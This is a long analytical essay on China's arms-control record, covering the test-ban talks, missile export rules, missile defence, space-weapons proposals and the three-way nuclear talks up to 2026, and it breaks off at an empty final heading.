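In June 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that the administration was considering allowing nuclear tests with yields of up to several hundred tons. The Pentagon and the heads of the armed services favoured a limit of 500 tons, which would have let experienced laboratories learn a good deal. In August President Clinton overruled them and committed the United States to a ban on tests of any yield. Johnson credits the decision to worldwide protests, which had grown when France resumed testing, and to pressure from states without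 nuclear weapons.

The outcome differed from that of 1963, when the leading powers kept the kind of testing they most needed. In 1995 the Americans gave up an exception that would have favoured them and that China had opposed. But the treaty still allows computer simulation and subcritical experiments, which use weapons material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both give an advantage to countries with well-funded laboratories and long test records.

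### What China demanded and what it dropped

China also wanted a large exception of its own, for peaceful nuclear explosions, which in theory can help with mining or excavation. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried such explosions, found few benefits and abandoned them. The explosions use essentially the same device as a bomb, so the exception would have allowed weapons research to continue.

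To meet this objection, China proposed allowing only the recognised nuclear-weapon states to carry out peaceful explosions. This would have repeated the inequality China had condemned in the NPT. India responded with an amendment to include any state that had already conducted a peaceful explosion. India would have qualified because it had described its 1974 test as peaceful.

For more than two years, with almost no support, China demanded that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. On 6 June 1996 Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban, and Canada then helped draft a clause that spared Beijing embarrassment. The clause lets a review conference consider peaceful explosions if a member asks, but every state at the conference must agree and members must then amend the treaty without opposition, so China had in effect dropped its demand.

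China did better on inspections. The United States wanted states to be able to use their own intelligence, including satellite data, when requesting a search of another country's territory. China objected that few states could gather such intelligence and that those states could choose what to reveal. Sha complained of a "self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". In 1993 Washington had insisted that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, but a search in Saudi Arabia found none.

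The Americans would not sign unless the treaty allowed states to use national intelligence as evidence, and China conceded. The treaty allows such evidence if a state gathered it in accordance with international law, a condition that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, also stated for the record that inspections had to respect sovereignty.

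The remaining dispute was over how many members of the treaty's 51-member executive council would have to approve an inspection. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes, which the Americans could accept. China wanted two thirds, or 34, and Sha said it could not sign unless the rule changed. The Americans did not want China, as well as India, to stay out of the treaty, and the two sides settled on 30. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's final draft.

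China had less success with some smaller demands. It asked for a separate article on security assurances and for satellites in the treaty's shared monitoring system, but the final text includes neither.

China also insisted, with Russia and Britain, that the ban not take effect until India, Israel and Pakistan had joined. The final text requires ratification by 44 named countries, including those three. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, replied that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons. She said the draft reflected the technological preferences of the nuclear powers. China had made much the same complaint in 1963, but it was now one of the powers India was criticizing. India refused to sign and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

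China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Only the United States signed before China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

### Had China finished testing?

China kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the test-ban negotiations. It carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, twice its average rate. On 15 May 1995 it exploded a device of roughly 100 kilotons, four days after NPT members had agreed that the nuclear powers should show "utmost restraint" in testing. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day.

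Realists expect states to accept limits only when the limits suit their military interests, so they can easily explain this pattern. In their view, China used the talks to gain time and signed once it had the warhead designs it needed. Gill and Medeiros think that China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions and the disputes over inspections probably helped delay the treaty. In early June 1996, China announced that it would stop testing after one more test, and it made its main concessions soon afterwards.

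China's government later supplied more evidence for this view. In 1999 the Cox Report, by a committee of the US Congress, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Beijing replied that its own scientists had mastered the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If either account is true, China had less need of further tests than outsiders had assumed. But the theft remains in dispute, and Beijing had an obvious motive to claim that it had developed the designs itself.

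Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), argues instead that China accepted real limits on its military power. He describes three ways that years in international institutions can change how officials act. They may copy how other delegations work, just to get by in an unfamiliar setting. They may want approval and fear disgrace, which he calls social influence. Or they may be persuaded and come to see their country's interests differently. He argues that this contact led Chinese officials to accept agreements that constrained China more than earlier ones had.

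The evidence for social influence is good. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about the test site near their borders. China's foreign ministry argued that the country's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake, while the weapons scientists recommended more tests. The leadership sided with the ministry. When China announced its moratorium, it said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, and it praised the weapons scientists at length.

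Some of the pressure was financial. Japan suspended its grant aid to China after the May 1995 nuclear test for the rest of that year. But most Japanese aid came as loans, which Japan considered stopping but continued. The lost grants were probably too small to have determined China's decision.

There is less evidence that China's leaders were persuaded. Gill and Medeiros conclude that the leaders justified signing in terms of national interest and had not come to believe in cooperative security. The specialists may have changed more. China's participation in arms-control talks had created a demand for experts, and by the late 1990s the foreign ministry, the armed forces, the weapons laboratories and universities such as Fudan all had people who studied the subject. Some worked with foreign colleagues and formed alliances across institutions.

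One of these specialists was Zou Yunhua, an army officer who served on the test-ban delegation. In 1994 she called a comprehensive ban "an inevitable development", which was more a prediction than an endorsement. In her later account, summarised in CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, she gives both kinds of reason for signing: China wanted to keep up with the trend of the modern world, needed peace for economic growth, and already had an effective nuclear force.

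The foreign ministry set up its arms-control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI policy, in the autumn of 1997. This was after China had decided to sign, so the department resulted from the new expertise and cannot have led to the decision. But Sha, its first head, had already brought a stronger team of technical and legal advisers to Geneva during the talks.

Neither reading fits all the evidence. China had promised in October 1993 to conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", and the US Congress had already set September 1996 as its own target. Chinese warhead designers are unlikely to have independently needed exactly that long. More probably, China's leaders accepted a political deadline and the weapons programme used all the time available before it. Gill and Medeiros suggest that the leaders may also have expected to go on testing after 1996, either until the treaty took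 effect or through an exception for peaceful explosions. China got neither option and signed anyway, which supports Johnston's view that it gave something up.

It is uncertain how much China gave up by ending its tests. The scientists' protests are not conclusive evidence, since American defence officials also wanted to keep some tests. China had probably obtained most of what it needed for its existing plans but given up some ability to adapt if American missile defences improved.

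### American pressure and incentives

Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing China's behaviour on proliferation. He writes mainly about China's exports, and the evidence for American influence is stronger there than on the test ban, where many governments pressed China at once.

Nuclear exports are the clearest case. The United States and China had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation in 1985, but Washington had never put it into practice. The Clinton administration offered to do so if China stopped helping other countries' nuclear programmes. It also threatened sanctions after a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. In May 1996 China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that was closed to international inspectors. In October 1997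 it promised Washington in writing not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and gave up plans to supply Iran with two power reactors and a uranium-processing plant.

Chinese leaders seem to have wanted better relations with Washington more than access to American reactors. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that this was the leaders' main aim, and that China's nuclear industry could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. Pressure of this kind therefore works best while Beijing values the relationship. China also tended to interpret its promises narrowly, including several on missile exports. Its officials described the Iranian reactor sale as "suspended", while the Americans considered it cancelled.

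### Signed but not ratified

China has still not ratified the CTBT. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Sha, who had helped negotiate it, wrote in 2014 that China would certainly ratify if the United States did. In the same article he said America's real aim had been to secure the overwhelming superiority of its arsenal. Two years later he called the treaty the most significant disarmament agreement since the founding of the United Nations. He evidently thought a treaty could serve American dominance and still be worth signing.

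China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is before the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and that China will never be the obstacle to its taking effect. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and China is one of several that have not yet done so. By waiting for the United States to ratify, China also keeps the legal option to test again if the treaty collapses. Its declared moratorium on testing has nevertheless lasted since July 1996, although American officials have more recently accused it of testing in secret.

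## 1987 to 2021: export-control groups, missile defence and weapons in space

In a supplier group, the states that make a technology agree among themselves whom to sell it to, whereas any state could join the treaties that China signed in the 1990s. The group's members draw up a list of goods, and each uses its own licensing law to refuse risky sales. The four main groups cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological goods, missiles, and conventional arms. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, China long criticised all four as cartels that protected the technological lead of advanced Western countries.

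### Missile rules made without China

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) came out of talks that the United States began with six other rich democracies in late 1982 (Speier, 1995, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*). The seven countries announced it in April 1987 and agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors or court.

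According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, China was one of the countries the regime's founders wanted to keep missile technology from. In 1988 Washington discovered that China had sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, and began pressing Beijing to follow the regime's new rules.

Chinese officials replied that they had no duty to obey rules they had not helped to write. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) quotes Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, who complained in 1991 that the founders had negotiated in secret and that their thresholds were "arbitrary and groundless". Chinese critics also asked why the regime left out strike aircraft, which can deliver heavier loads more accurately than missiles and which the United States sold in large numbers. Missiles were among the few weapons that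 Chinese companies could sell competitively. President Yang Shangkun cited a proverb in which "only magistrates are allowed to set fires" and ordinary people may not even light a lamp.

The complaint about aircraft was fair but incomplete. The United States answered that a ballistic missile arrives within minutes and is very hard to shoot down, so a few can destabilise a region in a way that aircraft do not. The rule therefore had a real safety purpose, but it cost American arms makers less than Chinese ones.

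Chinese companies had a lot of money at stake. In the 1980s the government cut its weapons purchases and told arms factories to earn their own income. The Saudi sale brought in about $3 billion, almost a quarter of China's published defence budget for 1988. Engineers designed another missile, the M-9, purely for export. The MTCR did not stop China from improving its own arsenal, which already included intercontinental missiles, so the disadvantage it locked in was mostly commercial.

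### Sanctions and pledges

In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on foreign companies that sold missile technology covered by the regime. Washington was now holding Chinese companies to rules China had not accepted. In March 1991 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said that China "should not be called upon to assume corresponding obligations" under an agreement among other countries.

That June the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan with a shorter-range missile, the M-11. It also blocked sales of fast computers and satellites to China. In November, James Baker went to Beijing, the first visit by a secretary of state since the killings of 1989, and China agreed to observe the MTCR's guidelines. China confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

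In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, although the United States had promised China in 1982 to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. Two months later, according to a former CIA official, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks this was probably retaliation for the F-16 sale, but Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, thinks China had probably planned the delivery anyway. Beijing denied the delivery, and the State Department judged it could prove only that China had transferred components.

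The two governments also disagreed about whether the M-11 was covered. China advertised it as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit. But a missile flies further with a lighter load, and the M-11 could exceed the limit when carrying 500 kilograms. The United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and in October 1994 China accepted that a missile should be judged by its "inherent" capability. It also promised a complete ban on exporting missiles that exceeded the limit, which went slightly further than the MTCR's own guidelines.

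Chinese companies then turned to selling parts and production equipment. In 1995 Chinese officials told the Americans for the first time that their pledge did not include the MTCR's annex, which lists those items. In 1998 Washington offered to support Chinese membership and allow more launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets if China controlled such exports. Each launch earned $15 million to $30 million, but China turned the offer down. In talks that year on missile defence for Taiwan, the Americans offered to withhold the most advanced systems if China ended missile cooperation with Iran, but China wanted a ban on all such systems.

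China promised in November 2000 not to help any country build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published export rules modelled on the MTCR's. By then it had adopted most of the content of an agreement it had called discriminatory, in stages that usually came before a summit or in return for the end of sanctions. This suggests that Chinese leaders regarded missile exports mainly as something to bargain with. They bargained partly over Taiwan, a security interest they considered at least as important as the one Washington was raising.

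### Why the group did not admit China

In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). According to Zaborsky, it hoped to gain, among other things, satellite launches, a role in the International Space Station and access to technology that non-members could not buy. It had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group that May, three weeks after signing a contract to build Pakistan a reactor. The group's rules would have forbidden the contract if China had signed it after joining.

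The MTCR admits members only by consensus, and at its meeting in Seoul in October 2004 the 34 members could not agree on China. *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, in Arms Control Today, quotes an American official as saying "they're not there yet". Members were largely satisfied with China's control lists, according to the Danish institute DIIS, but they doubted that Beijing enforced them. The United States had imposed sanctions on eight more Chinese companies in the weeks before the meeting. In 2005 Russia and Britain gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, but the Arms Control Association found that all the members still wanted China to do much more.

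Opponents also worried that, as a member, China would see shared intelligence, escape some American sanctions and be able to block decisions. Zaborsky argued for admission anyway, saying that keeping China out would encourage it to go on selling. He also noted that the regime had relaxed its standards for others and that joining had become a matter of political and commercial bargaining.

That last point gives the cartel charge some support, but the doubts about enforcement were justified. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States penalised the Chinese trader Li Fangwei or his companies 14 times over missile goods for Iran. Kan reports that China did not arrest him, even though foreign reporters could reach him.

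China's application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime was still under review in April 2026, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. In 2011 the Chinese foreign ministry credited the regime with a "certain positive role". Sha Zukang, a retired test-ban negotiator, was harsher in a September 2021 speech. He accused the United States of giving itself exemptions and urged China to write its own missile export rules instead of joining, according to the South China Morning Post's *China should ‘fine-tune’ nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*.

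### Missile defence and a small nuclear force

While Washington was pressing China over missile exports, it was also developing missile defences. Such defences can matter a great deal to a small nuclear power, even if they would hardly matter to a large one.

Suppose that China has 20 long-range missiles with one warhead each, about the number Medeiros gives for the years around 2000. An American first strike destroys 16 of them. If the United States has no missile defence, the remaining four can destroy four American cities, which is probably enough to deter the strike.

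Now suppose that the United States has 16 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target, and fires four at each incoming warhead. The chance that a given warhead gets past all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the four warheads gets through is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23 per cent, so the retaliation China could previously be confident of would probably fail.

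The same 16 interceptors would make almost no difference to Russia. If Russia had 2,000 warheads and lost the same share of them, 400 would survive and at least 384 would get through. The interceptors would not save the United States from an unprovoked Chinese attack, since 16 of them cannot stop 20 warheads. They would endanger China if the United States struck first, and China's missiles were easy targets because they stood in fixed silos without fuel or warheads.

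China can respond by building more missiles. If it had 100 instead of 20 and still lost 80 per cent, 20 would survive and at least four would get through. It can also hide missiles on trucks or submarines, or add decoys to draw interceptors away. The example leaves out decoys and assumes that every interceptor works independently, so real outcomes are much less certain. But a government that relies on a few surviving warheads has to plan for a defence that works well.

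American officials said that the defence was meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. In *US Missile Defence Plans*, Sha (2000) called this threat an "almost absurd pretext". Chinese analysts noted that two American reports on missile threats, in 1998 and 1999, had also named China's missiles. Americans had good reason to worry about North Korea, but a system that can stop a few North Korean missiles may also stop a few Chinese ones, whatever its designers intended.

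Sha also saw missile defence as part of a broader American plan. In his account, Washington would reduce Russia's arsenal through negotiation, keep nuclear technology from hostile states, freeze the quality of smaller arsenals with a test ban and cap their size by ending production of bomb material. Missile defence would then protect the United States from whatever weapons remained. This is a fuller version of the lock-in argument of 1963, though Sha had negotiated the test ban himself.

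### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

China never joined the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. But by 1999 it was one of the treaty's main defenders, and it joined Russia and Belarus in sponsoring a United Nations resolution that called on the parties to preserve the treaty.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The withdrawal was legal because either party could leave with six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

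Beijing's public response was mild. The foreign ministry expressed concern, and President Jiang Zemin stressed cooperation in a telephone call with Bush. Relations had improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Russia, the other party to the treaty, had called the withdrawal a mistake but had not escalated the dispute. In July 2000 Sha had warned that China would withhold cooperation on arms control if the United States deployed a national missile defence. But China published its missile export rules two months after the treaty ended and applied to join the MTCR two years later.

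Chinese officials and scholars have nevertheless come to cite the withdrawal often, usually alongside America's 2019 departure from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They conclude that the United States keeps arms-control commitments only as long as they suit it. Sha had made a similar point in November 1999, after the Senate rejected the test ban, when he argued that the vote could make countries like China reluctant to enter agreements with the United States (Pomfret 1999, *China Warns Of New Arms Race*).

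This is partly true, since a new president can leave a treaty that an earlier one negotiated, and the Senate can refuse to approve one that a president has signed. But nearly all arms-control treaties, including the NPT and the CTBT, allow withdrawal, and China accepted those clauses too.

China also learned that if no treaty limited American defences, it had to make sure that enough of its warheads would survive and get through. Chinese specialists give this as one reason for the growth of China's arsenal, though Kan reports that some Americans think China would have built more missiles anyway. In his 2021 speech Sha connected missile defence to China's oldest conduct rule, the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He suggested that the pledge might not apply to the United States unless the two countries reached an understanding on it, or Washington stopped taking steps that weakened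 China's strategic forces. The government has not adopted his suggestion.

### A Chinese and Russian proposal for space

In February 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its members would promise not to place weapons in space and not to threaten or use force against another country's satellites. The two governments submitted a revised draft in 2014.

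The proposal would have helped China against American missile defence by banning interceptors in orbit. A missile is easiest to detect and hit in the first few minutes after launch, and orbiting interceptors are one of the few ways to reach it while it is still over the interior of a large country. Chinese strategists had been warning for years that missile defence was part of an American plan to dominate space.

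Washington rejected both versions for two main reasons, the first being that nobody could verify compliance. An inspector on the ground cannot tell what a satellite in orbit carries, and an ordinary satellite that can manoeuvre close to another can also ram it. China and Russia wanted to agree on the ban first and leave verification to a later protocol. China's 1963 disarmament plan also lacked verification provisions.

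The other reason was that the draft did not ban ground-based anti-satellite weapons. In January 2007 China had destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile fired from its territory, scattering more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The draft would have let China keep such missiles and go on testing them against its own satellites, though not attack anyone else's. The American armed forces relied on satellites more than any other country's did, so they worried about this weapon more than any other.

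American officials therefore objected much as China had in 1963. They said the treaty would ban weapons the United States might build next but not those China already had. Their case was reasonable, but the United States had a similar weapon to China's. On 20 February 2008, eight days after China and Russia presented their draft, an American warship shot down a failing satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

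In 2021 the UN General Assembly urged an early start to work based on the updated draft, according to the United Nations, but the Geneva conference, which decides by consensus, has not negotiated a treaty. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. The General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, and China voted against it. Each country favoured the limit that restricted it less. The American proposal would have restricted tests of the weapon China had used in 2007 while leaving the United States free to put interceptors in orbit.

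### The 2021 resolution on peaceful uses

China took its complaint about supplier groups to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". According to China Daily (2021), this was the first arms-control measure China had proposed at the United Nations in 30 years. Its 26 co-sponsors included Russia, Cuba, Syria and Pakistan, which had been the main customer for Chinese missile technology.

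The NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons offer members peaceful technology in return for giving up the weapons. China argued that exporting countries were breaking this bargain by refusing sales based on lists that most countries had no part in writing. It wanted the supplier groups to be open and transparent and not to hold back developing countries, and it wanted the United Nations, where every country has a vote, to take up export controls.

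The United States, the members of the European Union and other opponents argued that export controls make peaceful trade possible, because suppliers will sell sensitive goods more readily if they trust the buyer not to turn them into weapons. They added that the treaties already had bodies for discussing peaceful cooperation, and they feared that a new process in the General Assembly would give political cover to countries that wanted weaker controls.

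Both sides were describing real problems. Many goods on the control lists have both civilian and military uses, so refusing to export them to stop a missile can also stop a weather satellite. But the treaties do not entitle a country to buy any particular item, and sales to Pakistan and Iran had shown the risk of suppliers making few checks on buyers.

The resolution passed in committee by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). China won the vote, but more countries opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it.

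China was not asking for an end to export controls. It belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its own export control law had taken effect in December 2020. The text it sponsored left countries' non-proliferation obligations in place. The Assembly adopted similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that all three expressed concern about national export controls as well as those of the supplier groups. By the 2022 vote, the United States had imposed its controls on advanced AI chips.

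## 2019 to 2026: three-way nuclear arms talks

The missile export rules limited what China could sell abroad, but in 2019 the United States began asking China to limit its own nuclear weapons, in three-way talks with Russia. The United States and Russia already had a treaty limiting theirs, New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*.

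New START was due to expire in February 2021, and President Trump wanted China to join any agreement that followed it. In May 2019 China's foreign ministry said it would take no part in three-way negotiations. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph of them.

On 8 July, Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department, told reporters in reply that China would be happy to join "the next day" if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. He called the invitation a ploy to divert attention and suspected that Washington wanted an excuse to abandon New START.

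Fu's offer resembled Zhou Enlai's disarmament plan of 1963 in that China would accept equality only on terms it expected the other side to refuse. Fu's terms would have required the United States to give up more than nine tenths of its warheads. Fu's suspicion about New START had some basis, since the Trump administration had already left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and never published a number that it wanted China to accept. But in October 2020 the administration was ready to extend New START for a year without China if Russia also froze its total number of warheads, so it apparently wanted more than an excuse to abandon the treaty. The United States and Russia could not agree on how to verify a freeze. President Biden later extended New START to February 2026 without China.

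### The three arsenals

SIPRI publishes yearly estimates of how many warheads each country had in January. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives the 2026 estimates.

| | January 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,800 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,420 |
| China | 320 | 620 |

By this count the United States had 18 times as many warheads as China in 2020 and eight times as many in 2026. The American total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without them the United States had 3,748 in 2023, according to the Department of Energy figure in TRT Global's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. That is about six times China's present number.

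China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, and outside estimates differ on how fast it has grown. SIPRI's figures imply that it nearly doubled in six years. The Pentagon started from a lower figure and estimates that it roughly tripled, from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026) reports. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

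In October 2026 Trump said that China would catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons within five years, and in November he said ten. At the Pentagon's estimated rate of about 100 new warheads a year, China would need about 30 years to reach the present American stockpile. It could reach New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in about nine years, but only if it deployed every warhead it had.

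### The case for staying out

Chinese officials' main argument against joining the talks is that China's nuclear forces are much smaller than America's. In 2025 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries' forces were "not at the same level at all" and that their nuclear policies were totally different. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it says it needs only enough weapons to retaliate. The United States keeps the option of first use, partly to protect its allies.

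Whether a limit would lock in the American lead depends on the kind of limit. A freeze at the numbers of January 2026 would preserve the eight-to-one American lead over China. Halving all three arsenals would preserve it too, and would leave China with about 310 warheads to survive a first strike and get past missile defences. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, though the United States would still have some 2,000 more in reserve. China's objection is therefore strong against a freeze or proportional cuts and much weaker against an equal ceiling, but Beijing has declined to negotiate over any of them.

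China also objects to unequal demands for transparency. Under New START each side declared how many weapons it had and where it based them, and let inspectors check. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still be sure of retaliating, but a country with few may depend on hiding them. Chinese officials say that openness about intentions, such as the no-first-use pledge, matters more than openness about numbers. China's argument was stronger when it had about 20 long-range missiles in fixed silos. It now has hundreds of warheads and many mobile missiles, and its secrecy encourages other governments to plan for the worst.

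The remaining argument is that the countries with the most weapons have a duty to cut first. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated it at the United Nations in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He called on the state with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions" instead of pursuing the world's most modern deterrent. He evidently meant the United States, although Russia's arsenal is larger by SIPRI's count.

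This condition has changed over the years. In 1982 Foreign Minister Huang Hua told the United Nations that the other nuclear powers should join in reductions once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped developing new weapons and cut their arsenals by half. The two then had more than 50,000 warheads. The United States and Russia now have about 10,500, roughly four fifths fewer, although both still develop new weapons. China can fairly reply that their arsenals are still far larger than its own. But it now asks for "drastic" cuts instead of a specific reduction, so nobody outside the Chinese government can tell when the other two will have cut enough.

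### The American reply

American officials put more weight on how fast China is building. If Washington and Moscow limit their forces while China keeps adding to its own, the United States has to deter both rivals with a fixed arsenal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued more simply in November 2026 that the three countries had "the overwhelming majority of nuclear weapons on this planet" and that it would be dangerous for their leaders not to talk, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026). The three do hold most of the world's warheads, but the United States and Russia have about 86 per cent and China about 5 per cent.

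Chinese officials deny that their country is in an arms race. In June 2026 Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that China kept its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). No Chinese official has said what that minimum is. China's arsenal has doubled or tripled, so it can still be the minimum only if China now needs more weapons than before. It may need more because of American missile defence. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin said Trump's plan for interceptors on the ground and in space threatened strategic stability.

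The American argument gets stronger as China adds warheads. With 200 or 300, China could say that its arsenal hardly affected the United States and Russia, but that will be hard to say with 1,000. Washington and Moscow may then be unable to agree on a new treaty without some assurance about China.

### Why China is building more

Scholars disagree about how far China is reacting to American weapons. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan emphasise military fears in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023). They write that Chinese strategists worry about American missile defence and precise non-nuclear weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles, and fear that Washington has become more willing to use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war.

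In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to politics. In his view, Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a general source of strength that will make Washington accept China's rise and stop trying to contain it. They may not have decided exactly what the additional weapons would do in a war.

These explanations suggest different ways to negotiate. If Hiim, Fravel and Trøan are right, the United States could offer limits on missile defence in return for limits on Chinese warheads. If Zhao is right, that offer would not address much of Beijing's reason for wanting the warheads, because it values them for their political effect.

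*Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) had earlier found that Chinese specialists increasingly treated arms control in their writing as a contest in which strong states try to restrain their rivals and keep their own freedom. Johnston had described Chinese officials in the 1990s as becoming more cooperative through contact with international institutions. If both accounts are right, the effect of that contact was partial or did not last. The American withdrawals from treaties in 2002 and 2019 gave Chinese specialists reasons to change their minds, but China had also become strong enough to care less about foreign approval.

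### The meeting of November 2023

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control for the first time in almost five years. Sun Xiaobo, who also coordinates the foreign ministry's work on AI, led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted more openness about China's arsenal and suggested practical steps to prevent accidents. They later said China had not given a substantive answer.

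There was no second meeting. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China had also tied arms control to Taiwan in the 1998 talks on missile exports. The grievance was real, but the suspension also let Beijing avoid answering the American suggestions. Since the talks had not produced any limits, China lost little by suspending them.

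That same month China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers sign a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Beijing was still willing to discuss a rule on their use, at least one that matched its existing policy. The United States did not accept the proposal, partly because its allies rely on the possibility of American first use.

### The white paper of November 2025

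*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) sets out China's whole position. It is a white paper from the State Council Information Office, so it carries much more authority than a spokesperson's answer at a briefing. In it, the government repeated that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. The government said other nuclear states would join a disarmament process when conditions were right, but did not define those conditions. It also criticised missile defence and renewed its no-first-use pledge.

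The white paper treats AI as a new field of international security, alongside space and cyberspace. On military AI, the government calls on major powers to act prudently, keep weapons under human control and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. Only the last of these, which are otherwise rules of conduct, could in principle become a limit on capability, and the government proposed neither a threshold nor a way to measure it. On both nuclear weapons and AI, China accepts restraint in general and is most specific about how countries should use the technology.

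### New START ends, and a dispute over tests

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today. In their May statement, Xi and Putin criticised the United States for letting the treaty lapse. Russia was also at fault, because it had suspended its participation in 2023, and American inspectors could no longer check its forces. China had benefited from a treaty that limited the two larger arsenals and imposed no obligations on it, much as it had from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

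Fu's 2020 warning seems more plausible in hindsight. Trump again said he wanted a new agreement that included China, and again had none when the old one was about to expire, but this time he let it lapse. His demand for a wider agreement contributed to there being no agreement at all, though this does not prove that he invited China in order to escape the treaty.

The two governments also argued about nuclear testing. In October 2025 Trump ordered preparations for American tests and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, alleged that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. The head of the organisation that monitors the test ban said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. This does not disprove the charge, because a very small or well-muffled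 explosion could escape detection, but Washington has not published enough evidence to settle it.

An inspection under the CTBT could help settle the matter, but nobody can demand one until the treaty takes effect. Officials from the two countries have instead met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Fakti.bg describes reports in October that the officials had also discussed visits to each other's laboratories and test sites, but Beijing denied this.

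### The Shenzhen declaration

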